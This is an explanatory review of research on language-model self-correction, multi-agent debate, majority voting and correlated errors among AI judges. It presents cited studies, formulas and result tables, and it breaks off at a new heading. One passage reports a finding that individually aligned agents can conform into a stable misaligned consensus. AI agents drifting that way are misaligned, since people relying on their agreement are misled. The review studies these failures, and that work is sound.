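Learning to fix a prepared set of mistakes does not necessarily teach a model to fix its own. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model on a fixed set of first answers, it got better at correcting those answers but worse at correcting new ones it wrote itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) likewise found that training on artificial mistakes was not enough, even when they covered a wide range of plausible errors. Tsui reported an improvement after training on 5,306 examples, but measured it on planted mistakes, so the result is limited evidence that the model learned to fix its own mistakes.

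### What reasoning models do

Reasoning models, now commonly trained with reinforcement learning, often write remarks such as "Wait" as they work, but many of these remarks change nothing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer, using 3,427 mathematics solutions from each model. Over 90% of the rechecks only confirmed the previous answer. The work after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%. The study did not count mistakes the models caught before their first answer, so the models may correct themselves more often than these figures suggest.

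A separate request to review their answers can still help some newer models, depending on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview without giving them outside feedback. Scores improved most on a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a whole formula is true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by substituting the values into the formula. After one review, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 97% to 100%.

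On expert-level multiple-choice questions, which are much harder to check, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong.

The blanket claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date. But Stav and colleagues compared a reviewed answer with a single unreviewed one. Huang and colleagues had argued that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computing, for instance by asking the question several times without review and taking the most common answer. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether reviewing an answer works better than simply trying again.

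Some of the repairs may come from simply trying again. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, presumably because a fresh attempt sometimes succeeds even if the model hasn't found the fault in the first. The most accurate model in that study, from DeepSeek, was right 94% of the time but corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. It had few errors to correct, and those may have been the hardest.

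*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that four fairly small open models failed mainly because they did not notice their errors as they reasoned. But even when the models knew where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

### The standard behind the answer key

Most of these experiments used problems with a known correct answer. Even when the model had no answer key, the researchers did, and they counted a revision as an improvement if it moved the answer closer to the key. They were measuring errors within the frame. The researchers did not ask the models whether the question was a good one, so the results do not show that a model cannot object to it.

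The instructions for the review matter more when the standard for judging an answer is less obvious. In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues (2025) told models to draft an answer and then criticise it using a legal, ethical or psychological theory. The same sceptical review improved truthfulness by 6.12% but worsened results by 6.10% on a test of bias, where the models dropped conclusions that the text supported and gave neutral answers instead. Models following these instructions could not identify which task suited scepticism, and the researchers suggest choosing the theory to fit the task.

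Something similar happened in a word game that Stav and colleagues used, in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Many clues can be reasonable for the same targets. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so the drop may be specific to Haiku, but Haiku had no clear test for whether its first clue was good enough to keep.

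Training a model to correct itself could even make an error in the frame harder to correct. Suppose a developer used Kumar and colleagues' method on the clinic's scheduling model, with average waiting time as the score. If the model first put the patient with complex needs last and then moved that patient to the front, the average wait would rise. The bonus would then become a penalty, and the model would learn not to make that change.

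## Several models debating an answer

In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The method may correct errors because a model that misses its own mistake may still notice another's. The models try to persuade only one another, whereas in some other forms of debate they try to persuade a human judge.

### The procedure

Most studies follow a procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), describe its steps:

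1. Each model receives the question and answers it alone.
2. Each model receives the question again, together with every model's answer from the previous round, including its own.
3. All the models write new answers at the same time.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or reach a set number of rounds.

If the models still disagree at the end, the system usually takes the most common answer. Some designers let each model read only a few of the others' answers, or have a central model combine the answers after each round. Others tell one model to play devil's advocate. In all these versions, the models work on the same question throughout and get no new evidence between rounds.

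### Why belief in the right answer may not grow

A group of models that debates and then votes could do better than a single model simply because it produces several answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of debate from the effect of voting by comparing a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after they have debated. It also models debate mathematically as a process like drawing coloured balls from an urn.

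In this model, each debater assigns a weight to every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. To answer, the debater draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution defined by these weights, then picks an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, the chance of picking an answer equals the debater's belief in it. After each round, the debater increases each answer's weight by the number of models that gave that answer.

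Suppose there are two possible answers, and five identical debaters each start with a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one, which gives a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. On average, three debaters will answer correctly and two will not. Adding these answers to the weights brings them to 6 and 4, so the belief is still 0.6. The split may differ in any particular round, as the table shows.

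| Right answers out of five | Chance of this split | New weights | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 8 and 2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 7 and 3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 6 and 4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 5 and 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4 and 6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 3 and 7 | 0.3 |

The average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6. Lucky rounds that move the group towards the truth are cancelled out, on average, by unlucky rounds that move it away. Such a process is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present one. Choi and colleagues prove that a debater's belief is a martingale whenever it equals the average belief of the models the debater reads, as it does for identical models that all read one another.

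In this example, voting raises accuracy from 60% for a single debater to 68% for a majority of the five first answers. If the debaters go through one round of debate before voting, accuracy is 67%, because their votes then all depend on the same first answers, whether those happened to be right or wrong.

The theorem assumes that every answer adds the same weight, however good the argument behind it. A debater that could recognise a sound proof would give it more weight than a bad one, and its belief in the correct answer would tend to rise. To test whether real models behave as the theorem assumes, Choi and colleagues measured the average accuracy of five debaters after each round and found that it stayed almost flat.

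### Debate against a simple vote

They compared debate and voting on seven tests, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday situations (two tests) and people's preferences between replies. The table gives average accuracy in percent for groups of five.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| All read all, two rounds | 73.77 | 69.29 |
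| All read all, five rounds | 70.50 | 67.61 |
| Each reads some others, two rounds | 73.30 | 69.90 |
| Central model, two rounds | 65.51 | 60.94 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.91 | 72.42 |

The vote beat every form of debate on average, and longer debates tended to do worse than short ones. But for Qwen, the vote's lead depends on the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99%, a single model 81%, and the best debate in the table 76%. Without that test, the vote averages 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Llama's vote stays about two points ahead of its best debate even without arithmetic.

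These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones might make better use of a discussion. Choi and colleagues also tested a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, on two of the tests. On school mathematics it scored 75.7% alone, 94.0% after two rounds of debate and 94.3% with a vote, so voting without discussion gave about the same large gain as debate. Assigning roles to the models made some difference. When the smaller Qwen models played a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, they scored 84.2% on medical questions with debate and 82.4% with a vote. With a different set of roles for school mathematics, the scores were 89.0% with debate and 93.7% with a vote.

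The researchers then changed the rules to protect right answers. In one version, a model that agreed with the majority kept its answer. In another, each model adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions raised Qwen's average to about 76.3% after two rounds, still slightly below the plain vote. When the researchers used the answer key to stop any model from abandoning a right answer, the average after five rounds was 82.9%. Debates therefore produce right answers that the first vote misses, but without a key the models often abandon them.

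### When models share a misconception

The urn explains why a group of debaters may fail to improve on average. Estornell and Liu examine a worse case, in which many debaters start with the same false idea. They use the term "latent concept" for the idea somebody has in mind before putting it into words. The concept behind the question "4 × 4", for example, is multiplication. A model infers which concept is probably behind a question and answers accordingly.

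If θ stands for a concept, the probability that a debater gives a particular new answer is proportional to this sum over all concepts:

Σ P(new answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × P(answer 1 | θ) × … × P(answer n | θ)

The vertical bar means "given", and all the probabilities are the debater's own. A debater working alone would use only the first three factors. The remaining factors are the effect of the debate, since each answer the debater reads multiplies the weight of any concept that makes that answer likely.

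Suppose, for example, that a debater that has read only the question assigns the true concept twice the probability of a false one. It then reads three answers, each three times as likely under the false concept as under the true one. The odds go from 2 to 1 in favour of the true concept to 27 to 2 against it, so the debater gives the false concept a probability of 93%. If all three answers came from copies of one model with one misconception, the debater has treated a single mistake as three independent pieces of evidence.

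Estornell and Liu derive several results from this formula. As the number of identical debaters grows, the probability that another round changes the concept they rate most likely approaches zero. As more answers point to the same concept, the next answer comes to depend only on that concept and not on the question. They also define a model as having a misconception if it rates a particular false concept above the true one as an explanation of more than half of the questions about a subject. The more debaters share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy in the final round.

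These results rest on the strong assumption that once a debater has settled on a concept, the wording of the question and of the other answers no longer affects what it writes. An argument can then change the debater's answer only by making another concept seem more likely. The first two results also concern groups that grow without limit, while the debates in these studies usually have two to seven debaters, so they are little help in estimating the size of the effect in practice.

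Estornell and Liu doubt that adding more models would help, because models trained on similar data are likely to share misconceptions. They propose three changes between rounds of debate: keep the answers that differ most from one another, keep those most relevant to the question, or ask a model to find and refute misconceptions. They report that these changes improved results on four tests with GPT, Llama and Mistral models.

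The theory assumes that the question and its right answer both come from one true concept, so a misconception can only be an error made within the question's framing. In the clinic, a scheduler that puts the shortest visits first has made no error about its goal. If all the debaters agreed on that schedule, their agreement would count as a success under the theory.

### Why a system cannot easily keep only the good revisions

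A Qwen model was asked why an ice cube melts in a hand, and it correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice. When it learned that three others had chosen the reverse, it switched to their answer. A designer might hope to prevent changes like this one while still allowing useful ones. *One Axis, No Brake* (Yibo Hu, 2026) explains why that is difficult.

Hu calls a revision harmful if it abandons a right answer and beneficial if it fixes a wrong one. To block harmful revisions, a filter therefore has to determine whether the model's first answer was right. If it could do so reliably, the system could already identify which answers needed another look.

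Hu tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each model answered a question, saw a tally of other answers that disagreed with its own, sometimes with the others' average confidence, and then answered again.

Hu scored possible filters by AUROC, the chance that a filter gives a right first answer a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, with an average of about 0.72. These signals included the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to its answers and its internal activity. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, telling harmful revisions from beneficial ones was no easier than telling right first answers from wrong ones, and the exception was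 based on only 35 revisions.

A filter based on confidence caught about 95% of harmful revisions but also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A filter based on the model's written reasons for changing its answer scored 0.46, no better than chance. Neither a larger model nor training in reasoning solved the problem. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.81 on the science questions and 0.67 on TruthfulQA, and two small reasoning models scored from 0.64 to 0.73.

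Hu also strengthened or weakened the pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with correct answers. Moderate changes affected how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. At the strongest setting, one small model's rate of harmful revisions fell by 63 percentage points and its rate of beneficial ones by 30. Hu does not consider this a usable way to limit harmful revisions, although it might be worthwhile in a system where they greatly outnumber beneficial ones.

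The link between filtering and self-knowledge is true by definition, so the argument's strength depends on the measurements. As Hu points out, these are lower bounds, and someone may find a better signal. The definition also counts every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, even though a model can switch to another wrong answer.

### Groups that start mostly wrong

Hu next let groups of 6 to 24 models revise their answers for three rounds. The outcome depended heavily on how many models were right at the start. The table gives the share of questions on which the group's final consensus was right, with the range across runs.

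| At the start | TruthfulQA | School science |
|---|---|---|
| Group mostly right | 71–100% | 94–100% |
| Group mostly wrong | 0–32% | 0–36% |

On TruthfulQA, groups settled confidently on a wrong answer for 25–55% of the hard questions. On the easier science questions the share was 5–18%.

The tipping point does not have to be one half, because the models that are wrong may disagree with one another. Let p be the share of the group that is right, and let μ be the share of the wrong models that chose the most popular wrong answer. That answer then has the support of μ(1 − p) of the group. If models also give weight to confidence, and wrong models are r times as confident as right ones, the right answer leads when p is greater than μr(1 − p), or

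p > μr / (1 + μr)

Hu measured μ at about 0.61 and r at about 0.95, which puts the tipping point near 37%, close to where the experimental groups switched from ending wrong to ending right. If the wrong models had all made the same mistake and been as confident as the right ones, the tipping point would have been 50%. Shared misconceptions therefore make it harder for a group to recover.

Several obvious remedies failed. Going from six to 24 models made no difference, and neither did hiding the models' confidence from one another. Groups that combined three different models scored 60–66% on TruthfulQA, below the 71–77% of their best member. When a minority had the right answer, the majority outvoted it in 71–100% of cases, although each run had only five to 21 such cases. Hu also simulated groups with a filter to screen out harmful revisions. When at least four in five models started out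 wrong, groups using a filter with an AUROC of 0.89, the best Hu had measured, still got stuck on a wrong answer 41% of the time. Preventing nearly all such failures would have required an AUROC of about 0.96.

A panel of peers that was unanimously wrong caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed panel, so designers should at least avoid creating a false impression of unanimity. Hu also asked a model to state in advance what would justify changing its answer. In a small trial, about 37% of 76 harmful revisions broke the model's own rule, which would give a reviewer a reason to recheck them. Hu mainly recommends bringing in information from outside the group.

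The models in these experiments saw how many others had chosen each answer, but not their reasons. The results therefore show how the number of models choosing an answer influences another model, but not whether a good argument from the minority could have corrected the group. Newer models may also be less likely to change their answers, since those in Qian's committees rarely did so even after exchanging full messages. However, those committees answered opinion questions, and models that rarely change their answers are also less likely to correct wrong ones.

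A consensus can be biased as well as mistaken. Hu cites *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) as finding that individually well-aligned agents can pass a tipping point and settle into a stable, misaligned consensus. Testing each reviewer alone may therefore miss a fault that appears only when they confer.

### Failures in full debates

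In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of debate with full arguments, using nine models and 13 sets of questions, some of them about images. They read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer and sorted them by cause. In 65, the models had reinforced one another's false assumptions, which the researchers call collective delusion. In another 17, a model had given the right answer during the debate, but the final step failed to select it. In the other 18, either a model with the right answer gave in to the group, or the discussion deteriorated through repetition or muddled formatting.

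These numbers suggest that full debates fail more often because the models build on a mistake together than because of pressure on a model that is right, the problem Yibo Hu studied. The sample contained only failures, so it cannot show how often debates go wrong, and the numbers depend on people's judgments about which cause fitted each case.

The same study's results are more favorable to debate than those of Choi and colleagues. The table compares Du and colleagues' debate procedure, using three models and two rounds, with a vote among five separate answers from one model. It shows average accuracy in percent on seven sets of text questions.

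| Model | One answer | Vote | Debate | Devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.1 |

Debate scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than the vote for four of the five models. Each set had 500 questions or fewer, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also found that debate used much more text and time than a single answer, for little improvement. Adding participants usually helped, but adding rounds rarely did.

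The last column shows a method in which one of two models must oppose the other. Designers add this devil's advocate to prevent groupthink, but here it lowered accuracy for every model, and most for the weaker ones. Telling a model to disagree does not help it find real faults, and Li and colleagues suggest that forced opposition introduces misleading arguments, which stronger models resist better.

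### Conditions under which debate beats a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate is more accurate than a vote on the first answers. They use the same formula as Estornell and Liu but reach a very different conclusion.

The proof assumes that answers based on the true concept are the most likely to be right, that no debater rules out any concept completely, and that the debaters' answers are independent of one another once the concept is fixed. It also assumes that at least one first answer clearly reflects the true concept, and that every debater assigns the question a higher probability under the true concept than under any false one. A model with a misconception, as Estornell and Liu define it, assigns a higher probability under a false concept for more than half of the questions. The optimistic theorem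 therefore excludes the condition that produces the pessimistic one. Both theorems can be correct, so a developer needs to know which one's conditions hold for the questions at hand.

One sound answer can help. In the earlier example, three misleading answers left a debater with odds of 27 to 2 in favour of the false concept. If one of the three had instead been three times as likely under the true concept as under the false one, the odds would still have favoured the false concept, but only by 9 to 6, and the debater's belief in the true concept would have been 40% instead of 7%.

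In the experiments, seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds as they judged answers or solved problems. Results were mixed for two of the models.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 Flash, vote | Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate | Llama 3.1 8B, vote | Llama 3.1 8B, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (judging answers) | 77.8 | 81.8 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| JudgeBench (judging answers) | 66.1 | 68.1 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
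| TruthfulQA | 72.0 | 74.3 | 53.9 | 55.3 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | 81.5 | 82.3 | 81.8 | 74.0 |

Gemini, the strongest model in the study, gained from debate on all four of these tests and on two others with images, but only the gain on LLMBar was larger than the reported margins of error. Llama lost almost eight points on BIG-Bench. Hu and colleagues argue that debate is most useful on complex tasks where the models disagree at first, and that a vote is enough for simpler ones.

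Their data also contain a pattern much like the one Yibo Hu found. On JudgeBench, the number of debaters with the right answer varied widely between groups at the start. Within two rounds, in most groups, either all seven debaters were right or none were. Debate had produced agreement in both cases, so a user could not tell from agreement alone whether a group was right.

### Diverse answers and honest confidence

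In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the martingale result and try to change the conditions that produce it. They start by making the first answers more varied. They take ten answers from a model instead of five, then choose five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

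Even if one of the first answers is right, the debate may not end with it. The theorem about diversity assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises, which seems plausible but is not guaranteed. In ordinary debates, more varied first answers were correlated with larger gains, but only very weakly (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

In the other change, each debater rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and the others take the score into account. In the urn, a high-scoring answer would add more weight than a low-scoring one. Suppose three right answers add 0.8 each and two wrong ones add 0.5 each. The weights go from 3 and 2 to 5.4 and 3.0, and belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.64. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief in the right answer rises in this way as long as more confident answers are more likely to be right.

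Untrained models barely meet that condition. Yibo Hu measured r at about 0.95, which means that wrong models were almost as confident as right ones. This may be why showing confidence made no difference in those experiments. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train their models to give accurate confidence scores and use other models' scores. The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics, which was part of the training, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that was not.

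| Arrangement | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, mathematics | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90.8 | 29.8 | 79.7 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary debate | 84.7 | 33.9 | 85.0 | 31.6 |
| Vote | 90.8 | 33.5 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| Diverse start | 92.0 | 33.4 | 86.3 | 32.1 |
| Diverse start, training without confidence | 89.3 | 35.3 | 89.1 | 35.0 |
| Diverse start, training with confidence | 93.2 | 36.1 | 89.0 | 35.2 |

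The full method beat the vote in all four columns, so debate can outperform voting when its designers add what the ordinary procedure lacks. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from confidence. On GPQA, models trained only to pick the best answer from a debate did almost as well, which suggests that much of the improvement there came from training of any kind.

Confidence is also least reliable where a group most needs it to identify the right answer. If a popular misconception makes models more confident in wrong answers, the same rule can lower the group's belief in the right one. With an added weight of 0.5 for each of three right answers and 0.8 for each of two wrong ones, that belief falls from 0.60 to 0.56. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that poorly calibrated confidence could undermine their method. They also note that the urn model leaves out the effects of the order in which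 models read answers and any rethinking a model does by itself.

Diversity in this method means different answers to the same question. If the clinic generated ten schedules and kept the five most varied, the debaters would have more to discuss but would still compare the schedules by average waiting time.

### Ending outside the range of the first opinions

In many mathematical models of group opinion, each member moves towards an average of the others' views. If three forecasters put the chance of rain at 20%, 30% and 40%, repeated averaging cannot move any of them below 20% or above 40%. *Hidden Anchors* (2026) describes deliberations between AI models in which opinions moved outside their initial range, which averaging alone cannot explain.

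A group can have good reason to move outside the range of beliefs its members held before the debate. Suppose two models start with even odds on a claim, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that raises its belief to 60%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after the models share their evidence, the odds are 2.25 to 1 and both should assign the claim a probability of 69%. But a group can also leave the range by chance. The five debaters in the urn example all start at 0.6, and a single round can move them to 0.8 or 0.3 even though none of them has learned anything about the question.

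Models in a debate can reach an answer outside the range of their first proposals and still keep the same frame. In the clinic example, suppose three models propose seeing the patient with complex needs first, second and third, respectively, which gives average waits of 37.5, 30 and 22.5 minutes. In discussion they notice that each move down the list saves time, so they agree to see that patient last, which cuts the average wait to 15 minutes. This schedule is the best one under the clinic's goal, but it makes the frame's error worse.

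A model can also step outside the frame without leaving the range. For example, one of the models could keep its proposal of 22.5 minutes but ask whether average waiting time is the right thing to minimise. An experiment can detect such an objection only if the response format lets the models express it. Yibo Hu's models could reply only with one of the listed options and a confidence score, so they had no way to object to the question.

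## Votes and pooled findings from different models

If one model in a group does object to the question, the objection can still be lost when the system combines the group's work. A majority vote keeps only the answer that most models gave, while a pooled list keeps every fault that any reviewer reported. Suppose nine reviewers check the clinic's schedule and only one writes that the frailest patients always go last. In a vote, the schedule is approved eight to one, but in a pooled list, the remark is still there for people to read.

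Pooled lists also keep false alarms. If each of nine reviewers independently flagged one sound schedule in ten, 61% of sound schedules would get at least one false alarm. A majority vote would flag only about one in a thousand.

### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is right, that they all have the same chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. If that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

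The majority of nine voters is right whenever five or more of them are. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine right votes are 17.2%, 26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%, which add up to about 90%.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
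| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

As the last column shows, the theorem's effect reverses if a misleading question draws most voters to the wrong answer. A larger panel is then more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

### The effective number of votes

The theorem also requires that errors be independent. Models trained on similar text may share misconceptions, just as jurors may all believe the same misleading witness.

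Researchers measure how much two judges share their errors by scoring each judge 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right, then calculating the correlation between the two lists of scores. If each judge is wrong on 30 items in 100, both would be wrong on about nine of the 100 if their errors were independent, and on about 17 if the correlation were 0.39.

The average correlation between judges, r, gives the effective number of votes in a panel of n judges:

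n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. A correlation of r between votes makes them tend to rise and fall together, which multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. Nine votes with a correlation of 0.44 count as 9/4.52, or about two. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a thousand votes with that correlation would count as fewer than 2.3 independent votes.

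In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. The models took four tests of 1,000 items each. In MNLI and SNLI, they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they had to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses. The right answer in these three tests was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. In RewardBench, the models had to pick the better of two replies.

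| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Vote of nine, % right | Best judge, % right | Predicted for independent judges, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which judges with the same error patterns voted independently. The real panel did much worse than the simulated one on all four tests, and worse than its best member on three of them.

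Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split votes, with 90.9% correct, compared with 63.1% of majority answers when at least one judge dissented.

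Choosing judges from different companies did little to help. The most closely correlated pair on MNLI was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven counted as 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, because its votes had mostly reinforced other judges' errors.

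Models can be expected to share some errors, because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people as a measure of difficulty and found that it explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Some of the answers counted as errors may also have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since a model was marked wrong for taking the minority's reading even where people were almost evenly split. But ambiguity cannot fully explain the shortfall, because the judges still counted as only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

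The comparison with the best judge somewhat understates the value of voting, because a developer needs an answer key to find the best judge. On MNLI the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy and the vote reached 72.0%, so voting was an improvement for a developer who couldn't tell which judge to trust. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes added little, and the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

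### Models that choose the same wrong answer

If two judges get the same item wrong in different ways, their votes cancel out. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong option. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

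Random picking is a low standard for comparison, because question writers usually include some tempting wrong options that people working separately would also choose. Even so, some pairs of models agreed strikingly often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

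More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Part of the reason may be that the questions strong models still get wrong have the most plausible wrong options. Replacing the weak models in a panel with stronger ones makes the panel more accurate but not more independent.

Shared errors also distort reviews. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, this tended to inflate the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because their correct answers didn't match the key where the grader was wrong.

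The same researchers simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, that would have happened to only 0.3%. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so this share doesn't measure how often the models were wrong. But an applicant whom the models undervalued would have gained little from applying to more firms.

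Correlated errors can make a vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, which was above their average of 0.746 but below the top four models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

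At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that no method of combining the votes recovers it without an answer key. The 98.4% is weaker evidence of the group's knowledge than it seems, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. The models were not guessing, and all 15 were right on 95 of the questions. But when only one or two models chose the right option, they may not have known the law.

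Identifying the right answer is also the main difficulty with keeping minority answers to questions of this kind. A pool that contains every option must contain the right one, but it is useless until someone can tell which one that is. A pooled list of faults is more useful because the reader can check each entry against the work under review.

### Programs written to one specification

Software engineers hoped for independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority output. Engineers reasoned that programs written by teams working apart would rarely fail on the same input.

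John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and did not cooperate. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs.

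Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right output more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have coincided far less often. The students had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were hard for everyone and led different people into related mistakes.

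Those were errors in implementing the specification. A fault in the specification itself would have been worse, because the better a team followed the specification, the more faithfully its program would have reproduced the fault. All 27 versions could then have agreed on every input. The experiment could not have detected such a fault either, since Knight and Leveson checked the outputs against another program that met the same requirements.

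Rubrics can have a similar effect on AI judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the same criteria to three language models and to Jev, the reviewer that returns probabilities instead of text. The judges assessed work that included learners' essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. The researchers had expected that such different kinds of judge might make different mistakes.

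On six of the seven sets of work with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unwritten conventions could explain this. The human raters had each benchmark's instructions, while the judges had the researchers' version of the rubric, which may not have conveyed how generously people used the scale. If so, part of the shared error came from the rubric, and another judge using the same rubric would probably have repeated it.

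However, the rubric cannot explain everything. Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same kind as Jev, received the same criteria and rated the work lower than people did on only four of the seven sets. On the essays, it matched the human score 47.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for Jev. A judge with different training may therefore partly make up for what a rubric leaves out. An ensemble of reward models, the scorers that guide a model's training, can also share errors when all its members learned from the same human judgements.

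### Errors planted in scientific papers

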